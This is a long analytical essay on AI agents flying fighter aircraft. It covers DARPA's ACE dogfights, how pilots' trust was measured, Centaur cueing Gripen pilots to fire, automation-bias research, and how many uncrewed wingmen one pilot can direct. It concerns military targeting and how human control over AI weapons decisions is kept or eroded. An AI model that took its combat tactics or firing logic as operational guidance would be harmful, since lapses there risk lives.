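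Heron's agent won mostly by flying head-on at its opponents and shooting, a difficult tactic that pilots don't often use. Caitlin Lee and two co-authors, one of them a fighter pilot, wrote in Aerospace America that the AI could aim its cannon with superhuman accuracy from "seemingly impossible" angles. A collision in a simulation also harms no one. Pilots who have spent their careers avoiding head-on passes will be slow to copy a tactic that could kill both crews.

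DeMay and colleagues conclude that AI agents could surpass human experts. That conclusion seems fair for this simulator, where the only other aircraft was always the enemy, so nobody had to identify it.

### Measuring trust in the L-29

After the contest, DARPA (2020) announced that the programme would next test the algorithms, and pilots' trust in them, on actual aircraft. Most of the trust work took place at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which flies two-seat L-29 jet trainers with sensors in the cockpit. SoarTech, a Michigan AI company, led the first phase, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021).

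*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes the main published experiment, which put nine pilots through nine live-flight scenarios. An autonomous agent fought the dogfight while the pilot monitored it and could take over. The pilot also had to manage the wider mission. This second task is essential because a pilot with nothing else to do can watch the AI constantly, which makes it hard to learn whether the pilot would be willing to look away.

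The researchers recorded three possible signs of trust in real time and compared them with conventional questionnaires. The signs were whether pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked what it was doing (eye trackers recorded where they looked), and their mental workload. Each sign can also have a cause unrelated to trust.

| Sign | How it might show trust | What else could explain it |
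|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | The pilot leaves the AI in control | The pilot is too busy to notice a mistake |
| Cross-checking | The pilot seldom looks at what the AI is doing | The second task is taking all the pilot's attention |
| Workload | It stays low while the AI flies | The fight has reached an easy phase |

Trust is a reasonable explanation for why a pilot seldom checks the AI if the pilot has a light workload and is doing well on the second task, but not if the pilot is overloaded and failing at that task. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis from the same laboratory, Thompson (2022) set out to separate the effects of the fight itself, such as the distance between the aircraft, from those of the tasks and displays in the cockpit.

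None of this establishes whether the pilot trusts the AI too much or too little. For that, SoarTech used a test from the researchers Okamura and Yamada, which Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, sets out with three probabilities:

- P_auto is the chance that the AI will succeed at the task.
- P_trust is the pilot's own estimate of that chance.
- P_man is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand.

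P_man is the pilot's chance of winning a fight, P_auto is the AI's chance, and P_trust is the pilot's estimate of the AI's chance. A pilot trusts the AI too much if P_trust > P_man > P_auto, and leaves it in control when the pilot would do better. A pilot trusts it too little if P_trust < P_man < P_auto, and takes over when the AI would do better. Suppose the pilot would win 60 percent of the time and the AI 75 percent. A pilot who puts the AI's chances at 50 percent will wrongly take over.

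But a pilot who puts the AI's chances of winning at 99 percent passes the test, because leaving the AI in control is still the right decision. That pilot may still be in trouble, because someone who is certain of winning won't plan for losing and will be surprised by the one fight in four that the AI loses.

The test also leaves out the other work a pilot gives up by taking over. If a pilot would win 60 percent of the time and the AI 55 percent, the test classes the pilot as overtrusting for confidently letting the AI fly. But letting the AI fly may be the better choice if the pilot also has three uncrewed wingmen to command. ACE is meant to free the pilot for that kind of work, so taking over should make sense only when P_man − P_auto exceeds some margin, and that margin should grow with the importance of the other task.

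P_auto is the hardest of the three to estimate. SoarTech wanted to base it on the AI's past performance in similar situations and show it to the pilot as, for example, a 75 percent chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Taylor reports that this number was difficult to compute and had to be reliable to be useful. An estimate based on earlier fights is also likely to be least accurate when an opponent does something new, which is when the pilot needs it most.

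SoarTech tried two other cues in a virtual-reality headset. One showed whether the AI assessed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and pilots found it useful, though some wanted to see it only when the fight was going badly. The other warned of the AI's next hard turn. A pilot bent over a map display could be hurt if the aircraft suddenly pulled 7 g, but the warning wasn't fully working when pilots evaluated it. The AI reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a rate people could follow.

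The published results are partial. Highland and colleagues showed that the three signs could be measured during a live dogfight, but left to future work the question of whether the measured trust was appropriate, too high or too low. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helped pilots divide their attention between the AI and their other tasks. With it, pilots performed better, trusted the AI more and had a lower workload. That supports the idea that a good cockpit can free a pilot's attention. But greater trust is an improvement only if pilots had trusted the AI too little, and a display that raised trust in a bad AI would do harm.

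There is also some doubt about what the pilots were trusting. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI in the L-29 generated control inputs, and a safety pilot carried them out. Smith and Schnell also only simulated the AI's control of the aircraft, although the manoeuvres were real. If the participants knew this, some of the trust the sensors measured may have been trust in the human in the other seat.

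DARPA planned to repeat the work in an aircraft actually flown by AI. Its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes a January 2023 simulator event on trust and announces trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. DARPA does not appear to have published results from those flights.

### The X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California can program to handle like other aircraft. ACE had planned to fly its AI on small drones first but went straight to the full-sized jet, saving a year or more. In December 2022, APL and three companies (EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI) each flew their own agents on the X-62A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. Some of the results differed from those in simulation, but the team met no major problems.

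Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that by September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights for the programme and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Over a couple of weeks that month, the AI flew mock combat against a crewed F-16. The testers had it defend first, then attack, and only then fly at the F-16 nose to nose.

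To keep the AI within limits, the team used several layers. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes a Pentagon update that lists the requirements. Some concerned safety, such as staying within what the aircraft can physically do and avoiding the ground and other aircraft. The Pentagon called the others ethical requirements:

- combat training rules, which pilots follow in practice fights so that nobody gets hurt
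- weapons engagement zones, the areas in which a weapon could hit its target
- clear avenues of fire

The team trained the agents to comply with these requirements and tested whether they did, because nobody yet has a method for formally proving that such an AI will behave as required. A software framework from Johns Hopkins APL sat between the agents and the aircraft. It contained training rules, safety protocols and the simulated weapons, and APL says that without it "the AI agents can't fly the X-62A". As a final safeguard, two pilots sat in the aircraft and could disengage the AI with a switch that worked independently of it.

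An agent can learn a limit in training, or separate software can enforce it. An agent that has learned to keep its distance will do so in situations like those it trained on, but perhaps not in others. A limit enforced by separate software, as in the run time assurance that Hobbs and colleagues describe, applies regardless of what the agent has learned. The Pentagon's update doesn't distinguish between the two. In April 2026, the Test Pilot School tested enhanced safety rules on the X-62A that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users, which is closer to enforcement by separate software (the school's account is in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

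Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials withheld the dogfights' win-loss record for "national security" reasons and said only that the agents "performed well in general". Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, told a panel in December 2023 that in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed fighters, "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't make clear whether he meant flights or simulations, so his remark doesn't establish who won the dogfights.

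The secrecy about how often the AI wins matters less for safety than for testing the hypothesis. Pilots need this information to decide whether to leave the AI in control, and outsiders need it to judge whether those pilots trust the AI too much or too little.

### What it means that nobody used the switch

The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, in which the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet (610 metres) at 1,200 miles an hour. That figure is almost certainly the closing speed. At that speed, aircraft heading straight at each other would close a 610-metre gap in about 1.1 seconds.

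A safety pilot could not have done much in that time. Kendall estimates that even the best pilots take a few tenths of a second to react. If the pilot reacted in 0.3 seconds and the F-16 then instantly accelerated sideways at 5 g, it would move about 16 metres, roughly its own length, before the aircraft met. A real F-16 would move less because it would first need time to roll. The testers must therefore have relied mainly on rules and careful setups to prevent collisions at the closest point, and on the safety pilots for problems that developed more slowly.

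The unused switch is evidence, though not much, that the AI flew within its limits in a setting where a serious lapse could have killed people. Not all 21 flights included dogfights. Even if they had, a clean record would only show with 95 percent confidence that pilots need the switch on fewer than about 13 percent of flights. The flights also didn't all test the same AI. Col. James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, told reporters that engineers could load new software while the jet waited to take off and switch between versions of an agent in the air, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*. Such frequent changes are very useful for improving an AI, but they make it hard to build up a long record for any one version.

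Valpiani also acknowledged in 2024 that there was no way to get flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

He also defined trust differently from the Iowa researchers. In ACE, he said, it meant "compliance with these well-codified norms", together with achieving the objectives of the dogfight. That definition concerns whether the AI deserves trust, whereas the L-29 experiments measured what pilots felt and did. Pilots could refuse to take their eyes off an AI that complied perfectly, or be comfortable looking away from one that broke a rule once in a hundred fights.

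Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024 while AI chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. The flight showed that a very senior official was willing to risk his life on the AI and its safety pilot. It did not measure trust, and he was not trying to manage a battle at the time.

### Trust that changes during a flight

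*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as changing from minute to minute, whereas a count of disengagements gives only one measure of it per flight. The pilot takes over when trust falls below a threshold, which also changes.

The study used a small two-seat propeller aeroplane, not a fighter. Ribbit, a Canadian company, had fitted it with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. Three test engineers and two test pilots reviewed about 200 hours of data from 2021 to 2023, including cockpit video, and rated their trust and their threshold from 0 to 1.

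The threshold was low during taxiing because little could go wrong, though pilots sometimes took over because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. The threshold rose during take-off, and the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. Trust grew slowly during the cruise because the software consistently flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot, but the threshold was highest at landing.

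Pilots' trust in the software did not always follow its performance. Some tests required the aircraft to rock back and forth at increasing speed, and pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was. They knew the software had finer control but still disliked being thrown around by it. A dogfight involves much more violent movement, so a pilot might take over from an AI that is flying better than they could.

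The moving threshold also makes the L-29 data harder to interpret. A pilot may disengage because the AI has done something worrying, or because the fight has become more dangerous even though their opinion of the AI hasn't changed. A better AI fixes the first problem, but the second calls for more information or more practice in the dangerous phase. In air combat, the threshold would presumably be highest around the merge, when the pilot has the least time to take over and, if also managing a battle, the most other tasks to handle.

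The study's numbers are only illustrative. The participants had flown the original tests, they rated their trust afterwards from memory and video, and five of the seven authors work for Ribbit. Wang and colleagues accept that their models can't yet make detailed predictions. Their general findings are still consistent with the slower change in F-16 pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, which took about three years. A pilot might take several years to trust a dogfighting AI and still lose that trust in two seconds during a fight.

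### Live sensors in 2026

Earlier tests had mostly given the AI simulated sensor data, which is much cleaner than data from real sensors. In April 2026, the X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds aircraft by their heat. An AI agent used its data to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). A safety pilot was still aboard. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* adds that the AI did this without radar, so the aircraft emitted no radar signals that could reveal it.

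This closes part of the gap between the simulator and combat, because an AI must keep control when its data are noisy to be useful in a fight, and this one did so well enough to complete the intercepts. Lockheed Martin says that delegating such tasks gives pilots "bandwidth" for tactical information, which is also the ACE hypothesis, but its announcement contains no measurements of pilots' workload. The T-38 was the assigned target, and nothing in the company's account suggests that the AI had to work out whether the aircraft was hostile.

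The Test Pilot School also flew an agent from an outside supplier that month. The X-62A is due to receive a new radar and better data links. Lockheed Martin has used Iowa's L-29s for AI-flown intercepts, which TWZ reports included a mock air-to-air mission directed by an airborne controller. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, focuses on fights between several aircraft beyond visual range.

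### From manoeuvring to targeting

The public results show that AI can dogfight very well in a simulator and can fly a real F-16 against another one without breaking the training rules. They give less support to the second half of the hypothesis, that a pilot can then turn to managing the battle, because no published experiment has had an AI directly fly the aircraft while the pilot worked on another task. Pilots in the L-29 had a second task, but the AI wasn't directly flying the aircraft. The AI did fly the X-62A, but the safety pilots' job was to watch it, which the hypothesis says a pilot should eventually be able to stop doing.

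DARPA also treats the dogfight as a step towards harder tasks. In its summary of ACE, it says pilots must be able to trust AI in situations such as a dogfight before the technology moves on to fights beyond visual range. This order makes sense for a human, since a pilot who can handle a dogfight can certainly hold a heading.

In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate an uncrewed wingman of the new US type, argues that a task's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. He thinks operators should instead ask how closely the conditions match the AI's training. He describes a test flight in autumn 2025 in which the AI had only to hold an altitude and a speed inside an area on a map, which any autopilot could do. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a planned heading in case it caused a collision. By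 his standard, winning a hundred dogfights is little evidence that the same AI can tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one on a noisy radar.

Search also thinks operators should expect surprises and judge them on their merits, because an AI may find a good solution that no pilot would have thought of. This works for manoeuvres, where Heron's head-on attacks were surprising and effective, but it would be a bad approach to targeting. A pilot may reasonably wait a moment to see why an AI has made an unexpected turn, but should assume that an unexpected proposal to shoot is wrong until there is evidence that it isn't. Search does not include target selection or weapon use in what he expects the AI to control.

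Kendall's best-known argument for autonomy also applies mainly to manoeuvring. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," he said, because a person takes a few tenths of a second to act and AI takes a microsecond. That difference matters in a turning fight at 600 metres, but hardly at all when a pilot might have 19 seconds to consider a long-range shot. The pilot needs that time to find out what the contact is, and reacting faster doesn't help with that.

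The best argument for ACE from the point of view of human control, and the one real connection between the two kinds of trust, is that trusting AI to manoeuvre could improve the pilot's decisions about targets. Houck and colleagues found that overloaded pilots stop sorting targets and fire soon after detecting them. If AI took over the flying, the pilot might have enough attention left to check an identification properly. This would not require any trust in the AI's choice of target.

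DARPA's division of labour may not work well in a close fight, though. Suppose two aircraft are ahead, one hostile and one unidentified, and the AI turns in behind the unidentified one because it's easier to reach. The pilot still has weapon release authority, but can now shoot only at the wrong aircraft while the hostile one gets away. By choosing where to fly, the AI has partly chosen the target. To prevent this, the pilot would have to name the target before the AI manoeuvres, and the AI would have to stay with it or ask before switching.

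An experiment could test the hypothesis much more directly than anything published so far by having pilots fly the same scenarios twice, once by hand and once with AI actually in control. In both, they would have to identify contacts, some of them friendly. If they shot at fewer friendly aircraft when the AI was flying, they would have used the attention it freed as DARPA hopes. If they made as many mistakes, or more, the AI would have reduced their workload without improving their decisions to fire.

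## AI that recommends the shot: Centaur in the Gripen E

In May and June 2025, an AI agent called Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E fighter in mock combat beyond visual range and prompted the pilot to fire. The German defence company Helsing built Centaur, and Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, paid for the tests, known as Project Beyond. DARPA's plan for close-range AI left the choice of targets and weapons to the pilot. Centaur is more involved in the critical functions, because it sets up the attack and then recommends that the pilot fire.

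### The three flights

Saab (2025) dates the first flight to 28 May and the third to 3 June. Helsing (2025) says the flights took place over the Baltic Sea and that Centaur had "full machine control" for combat manoeuvres once the pilot switched it on. The agent used data from the Gripen's own sensors to plan, manoeuvre, attack and evade.

*Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) lists Centaur's other inputs as the mission plan, the rules of engagement and tasks from command and control. In an ordinary fighter, checking the rules of engagement is entirely the pilot's job. Neither Saab nor Helsing has explained how Centaur applies these rules, or whether separate software blocks a recommendation that would break one.

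The pilot kept the power to switch Centaur on, take back control at any time, and fire. The missiles were simulated, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Helsing mentions a "safety pilot", but the Gripen E has only one seat, so this was presumably the same person who received the prompts to fire, and who had to watch for unsafe flying while judging each shot.

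On the third flight, Centaur faced a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The testers varied the starting distance, the speeds and the aspect, which is the angle at which one aircraft is seen from the other. A radar aircraft supported both sides, and in some runs the testers cut off command-and-control data to see whether Centaur could manage without it. This was a sensible test of the agent, but the pilot also needs to manage without that data, and a controller's report may be the pilot's best outside check on a bad recommendation.

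Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that the first two flights took place "via a simulator", but Saab counts all three as flights. Perhaps the aircraft flew against a simulated opponent in the first two, since Saab mentions a real Gripen D only for the third. Shephard also reports that a pilot followed the agent's commands on the third flight, whereas Saab and Helsing both say that Centaur controlled the aircraft.

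Saab has not published who won. Marcus Wandt, the company's chief innovation officer and one of the test pilots, said only that a human victory is no longer "a given". Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025) reports that he found the agent's flying predictable and within the aircraft's limits. He also saw it feint missile shots before attacking again, as human pilots do. A feint is meant to look like an attack, so the pilot on board needs to know whether the agent is planning a feint or a real attack.

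### How Centaur learned

Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning, with copies of the agent fighting each other in simulation. Antoine Bordes, who runs Helsing's AI work, told reporters that the version on the third flight had gained about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours. Army Recognition reports a total of more than 500,000 simulated flight hours for the systems.

These figures are roughly consistent if a "year" means flying day and night, since 50 years contain about 438,000 hours. A human who flew 200 hours a year would need 2,500 years to reach 500,000. The agent has had far more practice than any pilot, but the total doesn't show what it practised. In their announcements, the companies describe fights against opponents and don't mention training with friendly or civilian aircraft. If the other aircraft was always an enemy, the agent had no chance to learn when not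 to shoot.

Saab integrated Centaur in under six months. The Gripen E keeps mission software separate from flight-critical software, so engineers can change the agent without disturbing the flight controls. Army Recognition reports that they can deliver an update within days. The separation limits what a faulty agent can do to the aircraft, but it doesn't prevent the agent from recommending a shot at a friendly aircraft. Because updates can arrive so quickly, a pilot who has learned when to doubt the agent might soon be flying with a different version.

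### Cue, instruction or command

Saab's English release states that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire". The Swedish release from Saab (2025) says the agent gave the pilot *instruktioner* (instructions) to fire, and Helsing's says it gave "fire commands to the pilot". Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reported that Centaur "issued fire commands against another human-piloted Gripen aircraft", leaving out "to the pilot".

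Without those words, a reader could easily conclude that the AI launched the missiles. In their accounts, the companies agree that the message went to a person. They don't say what the pilot saw or heard, how long the pilot had to respond, or whether the pilot ever refused. Breaking Defense notes that Saab also owned 5 percent of Helsing, so there is no independent account from inside the project.

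If Centaur had sent a command straight to a real missile launcher after choosing the target itself, the aircraft would have been an autonomous weapon under US policy. With a pilot authorising the shot, it would be semi-autonomous and would need no senior review. (Sweden isn't bound by the US directive, but its categories are still useful here.)

The difference between a cue and a command to the pilot is harder to define. A pilot can decide whether to act on a cue but is expected to obey a command. Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, told reporters that the pilot "is still the commander of the aircraft". If so, the agent should not be giving orders, and "cue" better describes the intended relationship. Whatever word a company uses in its press release, though, the cue is in practice a command if the display shows only FIRE and pilots nearly always comply.

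### From test flights to deployment

Saab planned more flights with Centaur for the rest of 2025, and possibly a simulated fight between two AI-assisted Gripens and two crewed fighters without AI. It doesn't appear to have published results from either. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that the two companies are still developing the agent.

Saab has meanwhile built its own agents. One of them controlled a Gripen E in beyond-visual-range trials, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists on 30 October 2026 that the agents were ready for operational deployment. He said the remaining delay depended on how quickly FMV and the air force could absorb them, and suggested "months, or single digits of years".

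According to AIN, Saab had been flying these agents for around two years. That would put their first flights in late 2024, before Centaur's, so the two years may include work on the ground. The trials covered tasks such as controlling an area and assessing battle damage. If one agent recommends a shot and another reports whether it succeeded, pilots will find it even harder to learn that an identification was wrong.

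Nilsson's claim that the agents are ready is also a manufacturer's judgement of its own product. Saab has not published how often the agents make mistaken recommendations or how often pilots catch them. A buyer would need both figures before deciding that the pilot's approval is a real safeguard.

Sweden still has time to ask for them in a new aircraft, if not in the Gripen. *Saab tapped to continue work on Sweden's next flagship fighter jet* (Höller, 2026) reports that the government chose Saab in September 2026 to continue concept work on a future fighter. Sweden had earlier aimed to choose its next combat aircraft by 2031. Saab also intends to use its agents in uncrewed aircraft, where the person who approves the shot would not be on board.

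### What a pilot needs in order to refuse

Fighters have long displayed a cue when a missile can reach its target. In an ordinary fighter, the pilot has usually picked the target and flown to the firing position, so the cue confirms that a shot the pilot was already considering is possible. When an agent has done that work, the same cue also reflects the agent's earlier decisions about which aircraft to attack, from what direction and at what range, and which other aircraft to leave alone.

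The agent also affects how dangerous it is for the pilot to refuse. By the time it recommends a shot, it may have flown the Gripen towards an enemy that is about to shoot, into a position that only makes sense if the Gripen fires first. The pilot then has a reason to approve the shot whether or not the recommendation is good.

To refuse for a reason, the pilot would need at least the following:

- **Evidence of identity.** A label such as HOSTILE isn't enough. The pilot needs to know whether it rests on an electronic signature, a controller's report, the absence of an IFF reply or the contact's behaviour, and how old each piece of evidence is. Without this, the pilot can repeat the error of the Patriot crews, who took their display's classification as something they had confirmed.
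- **Confidence, divided by question.** An agent may be 95 percent sure that its missile will hit and 70 percent sure that the target is hostile. A single score would hide the number that matters most to the decision.
- **Alternatives.** The display should show what happens if the pilot says no. Can the aircraft wait five seconds, attack another contact or turn away safely? The agent must also accept the refusal, and not simply ask again two seconds later.
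- **Time.** The pilot needs enough to look at the evidence before the last useful moment to fire.

A pilot who needs t seconds to check a cue before firing at range R must get the cue no later than range R + vt, where v is the closing speed. At the closing speed of 530 m/s used earlier, a pilot who needs ten seconds before a 40 km shot must get the cue while the aircraft are still about 45 km apart. If the cue appears at 40 km, the aircraft will be less than 35 km apart by the time the pilot has checked it.

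An early cue is a forecast, so the agent may change its plan before the shot is due. The display would have to flag any change of target and show whether the agent is planning a feint or an attack.

The pilot's approval is useful only if the pilot refuses bad recommendations more often than good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gives 1,000 cues and 20 of them are aimed at friendly aircraft. A pilot who refuses 5 percent of cues at random would, on average, prevent one shot at a friendly aircraft and give up 49 good shots. With independent evidence, the pilot might refuse half of the bad cues and still only 5 percent of the good ones, which would prevent ten shots at friendly aircraft and still give up 49 good ones. Testers should therefore measure the refusal rates for bad and good cues separately. A high approval rate alone doesn't show automation bias, since the agent may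 be right most of the time.

The pilot has little independent evidence for checking Centaur's recommendation, because Centaur already uses the aircraft's sensors and command-and-control data. The pilot may still have heard something on the radio, remember a route from the briefing, or notice that Centaur has counted a missing reply twice. The pilot's check is therefore useful, but only if the pilot has been following the fight.

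### How people respond to machine advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest experiment on something like this task. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Sweden, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After participants answered, some received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was said to be and recorded whether people changed their answers.

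People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge of AI, then levelled off among those with the most. General trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described also affected how much people relied on advice.

This complicates training, because a short course might move pilots from suspicion to overconfidence, although the study compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course. The participants were also members of the public looking at pictures, without the workload or danger of flying in combat. They answered before seeing the advice, whereas a pilot may get a shot cue before forming any view of the contact. The study may therefore underestimate how readily a busy pilot would follow a cue.

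Pilots seem to be prone to automation bias too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which some automated functions failed. One failure was a false engine-fire message, which the other engine instruments contradicted. The pilots who received it shut the engine down, and some later remembered supporting signs that had not been there.

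That false memory suggests that asking the pilot afterwards is an unreliable way to establish whether the pilot was in control. A pilot could sincerely report having checked the identification and be wrong. Recordings of what the display showed and where the pilot looked would be better evidence. The experiment was small, though. Airline pilots also have good reason to treat a possible fire as real, and shutting down a healthy engine is much less serious than shooting down a friendly aircraft.

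It also matters whether the advice cues the pilot or commands. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, reports a test of 27 pilots on simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where ice was forming, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. Both aids helped when they were accurate. When the aids were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, and pilots with the command display did worst, particularly in unfamiliar conditions.

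In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman reported a similar result from a simulated targeting task with 18 participants. Reliable automation made people faster. When the aid was usually right, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. A good shot-recommending agent will also usually be right, so its rare mistakes may be especially hard to catch.

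Together these studies support displays that show the pilot the situation rather than only a command to shoot. None of them tested fighter pilots in a long-range engagement, so their results can't be used to predict how often a Gripen pilot would approve a wrong recommendation. Saab and FMV could measure that by inserting wrong recommendations into simulated missions without telling the pilots when to expect them.

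### Remedies, and the seconds they take

Showing pilots how uncertain a decision aid is has helped them in at least one study. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, describes an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots used a neural-network aid for icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better and was more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working.

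The same approach could help with a contact that doesn't answer an IFF query. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands had 24 participants perform a soldier's identification task in a simulation. The aid could recognise friends with working transponders, but it labelled everyone else "unknown". Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was.

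A confidence display already on the screen takes little time to read, but a precise percentage that is wrong would make a bad cue more persuasive. Pilots in the icing study could also see whether their response was working and change it, which a pilot firing a missile has much less opportunity to do.

Another remedy is to ask for the human's judgement before revealing the machine's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who first recorded a provisional answer took no longer overall, but they agreed with the AI less often, even when it was right. The method may therefore increase refusals of good cues as well as bad ones.

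In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before accepting advice: asking for an initial decision, making them wait, and showing the advice only on request. Across 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. A pilot under attack may dislike them even more, and a compulsory delay would be dangerous when a missile is already on its way.

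In an air fight, the pilot could classify the contact and name the target at 50 km or earlier, before the agent recommended anything, without delaying the shot. Centaur would then manoeuvre against that target, show any new evidence that contradicted the pilot's judgement, and cue the shot once the target was in range. At 40 km, the pilot would have to decide only whether anything had changed, which might be possible in a few seconds.

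This returns to the pilot some of the work the agent was supposed to remove. Segertoft promises that a beyond-visual-range agent will give the pilot "a lot of free brain power" for other things, but a pilot who has to follow and identify each contact will have less of it. The approach also won't work against an enemy who appears at 30 km. For those cases, an air force would have to decide in advance whether the pilot can approve a shot on the agent's identification alone, and how many mistaken shots it will accept as a result.

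## One pilot commanding several aircraft: the workload studies

A Gripen pilot flying with Centaur has one agent to question, but a pilot with four uncrewed wingmen could receive requests for approval from four agents at once, each about a different target. The pilot would need evidence and a few seconds for each request, usually while also flying an aircraft.

Penney (2022), in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming*, cites industry studies that suggested six or seven uncrewed wingmen for each crewed aircraft. Laboratory work on robots makes that look achievable, although a robot operator, unlike a pilot, can usually sit still and give the robots full attention. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that people in one simulated search task gained little from extra robots beyond about eight, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites work in which one operator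 commanded eight to twelve.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can operate effectively the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich proposed it in 2003, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, as a measure of how much attention robots demand. It depends on *neglect time*, which is how long a vehicle can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and *interaction time*, which is how long the human then needs to restore it.

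fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a wingman can manage alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's attention. While it works alone, the pilot can attend to four others for 15 seconds each. The fan-out is 60/15 + 1, or 5.

That schedule works only if the wingmen need attention one at a time. Each of the five needs the pilot 20 percent of the time. If those needs arise at random, whenever one wingman needs attention there is a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one of the other four does too, and at least one has to wait.

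Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each wingman waits 15 seconds for the pilot's attention, the result is 60/30 + 1, or 3.

A vehicle may wait because the human is busy with another one, or because the human hasn't noticed that it needs help. The new formula suits the second case better, because only then is the pilot wasting time that could have gone to a wingman. Since the formula counts both kinds of waiting, it gives a somewhat low estimate of the pilot's capacity. A cautious estimate seems reasonable in air combat, though, because a wingman that waits 15 seconds may be shot down or lose its chance to fire.

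### Why the number is lower in a fighter

Neglect time depends on what is happening around the vehicle. On a quiet patrol, a wingman may need no input from the pilot for ten minutes. In a fight, the enemy turns, formations split up and the pilot's last instruction goes out of date. At the closing speed of 530 m/s used earlier, a pilot who checks on a wingman when the enemy is 80 km from it and checks again a minute later will find the enemy at 48 km. If the shot is due at 40 km, the pilot has about 15 seconds left.

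The wingmen are also likely to need attention at the same time because they are facing the same enemy formation. If two of them identify their targets at 50 km and request permission to fire at 40 km, the pilot has 19 seconds to check both. A pilot who needs ten seconds to check each one properly is a second short. Fan-out is an average over a whole mission, so it could be manageable even if the pilot couldn't handle those 19 seconds.

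The pilot's own aircraft also takes a large share of attention. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. If we assume that flying, watching the sensors and talking on the radio take half of a fighter pilot's time, which may be low for combat, 20 percent is left below the 70 percent limit. One wingman needs 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20 percent. This pilot can therefore direct one wingman, or two by being busy 90 percent of the time, compared with the five allowed by the original formula.

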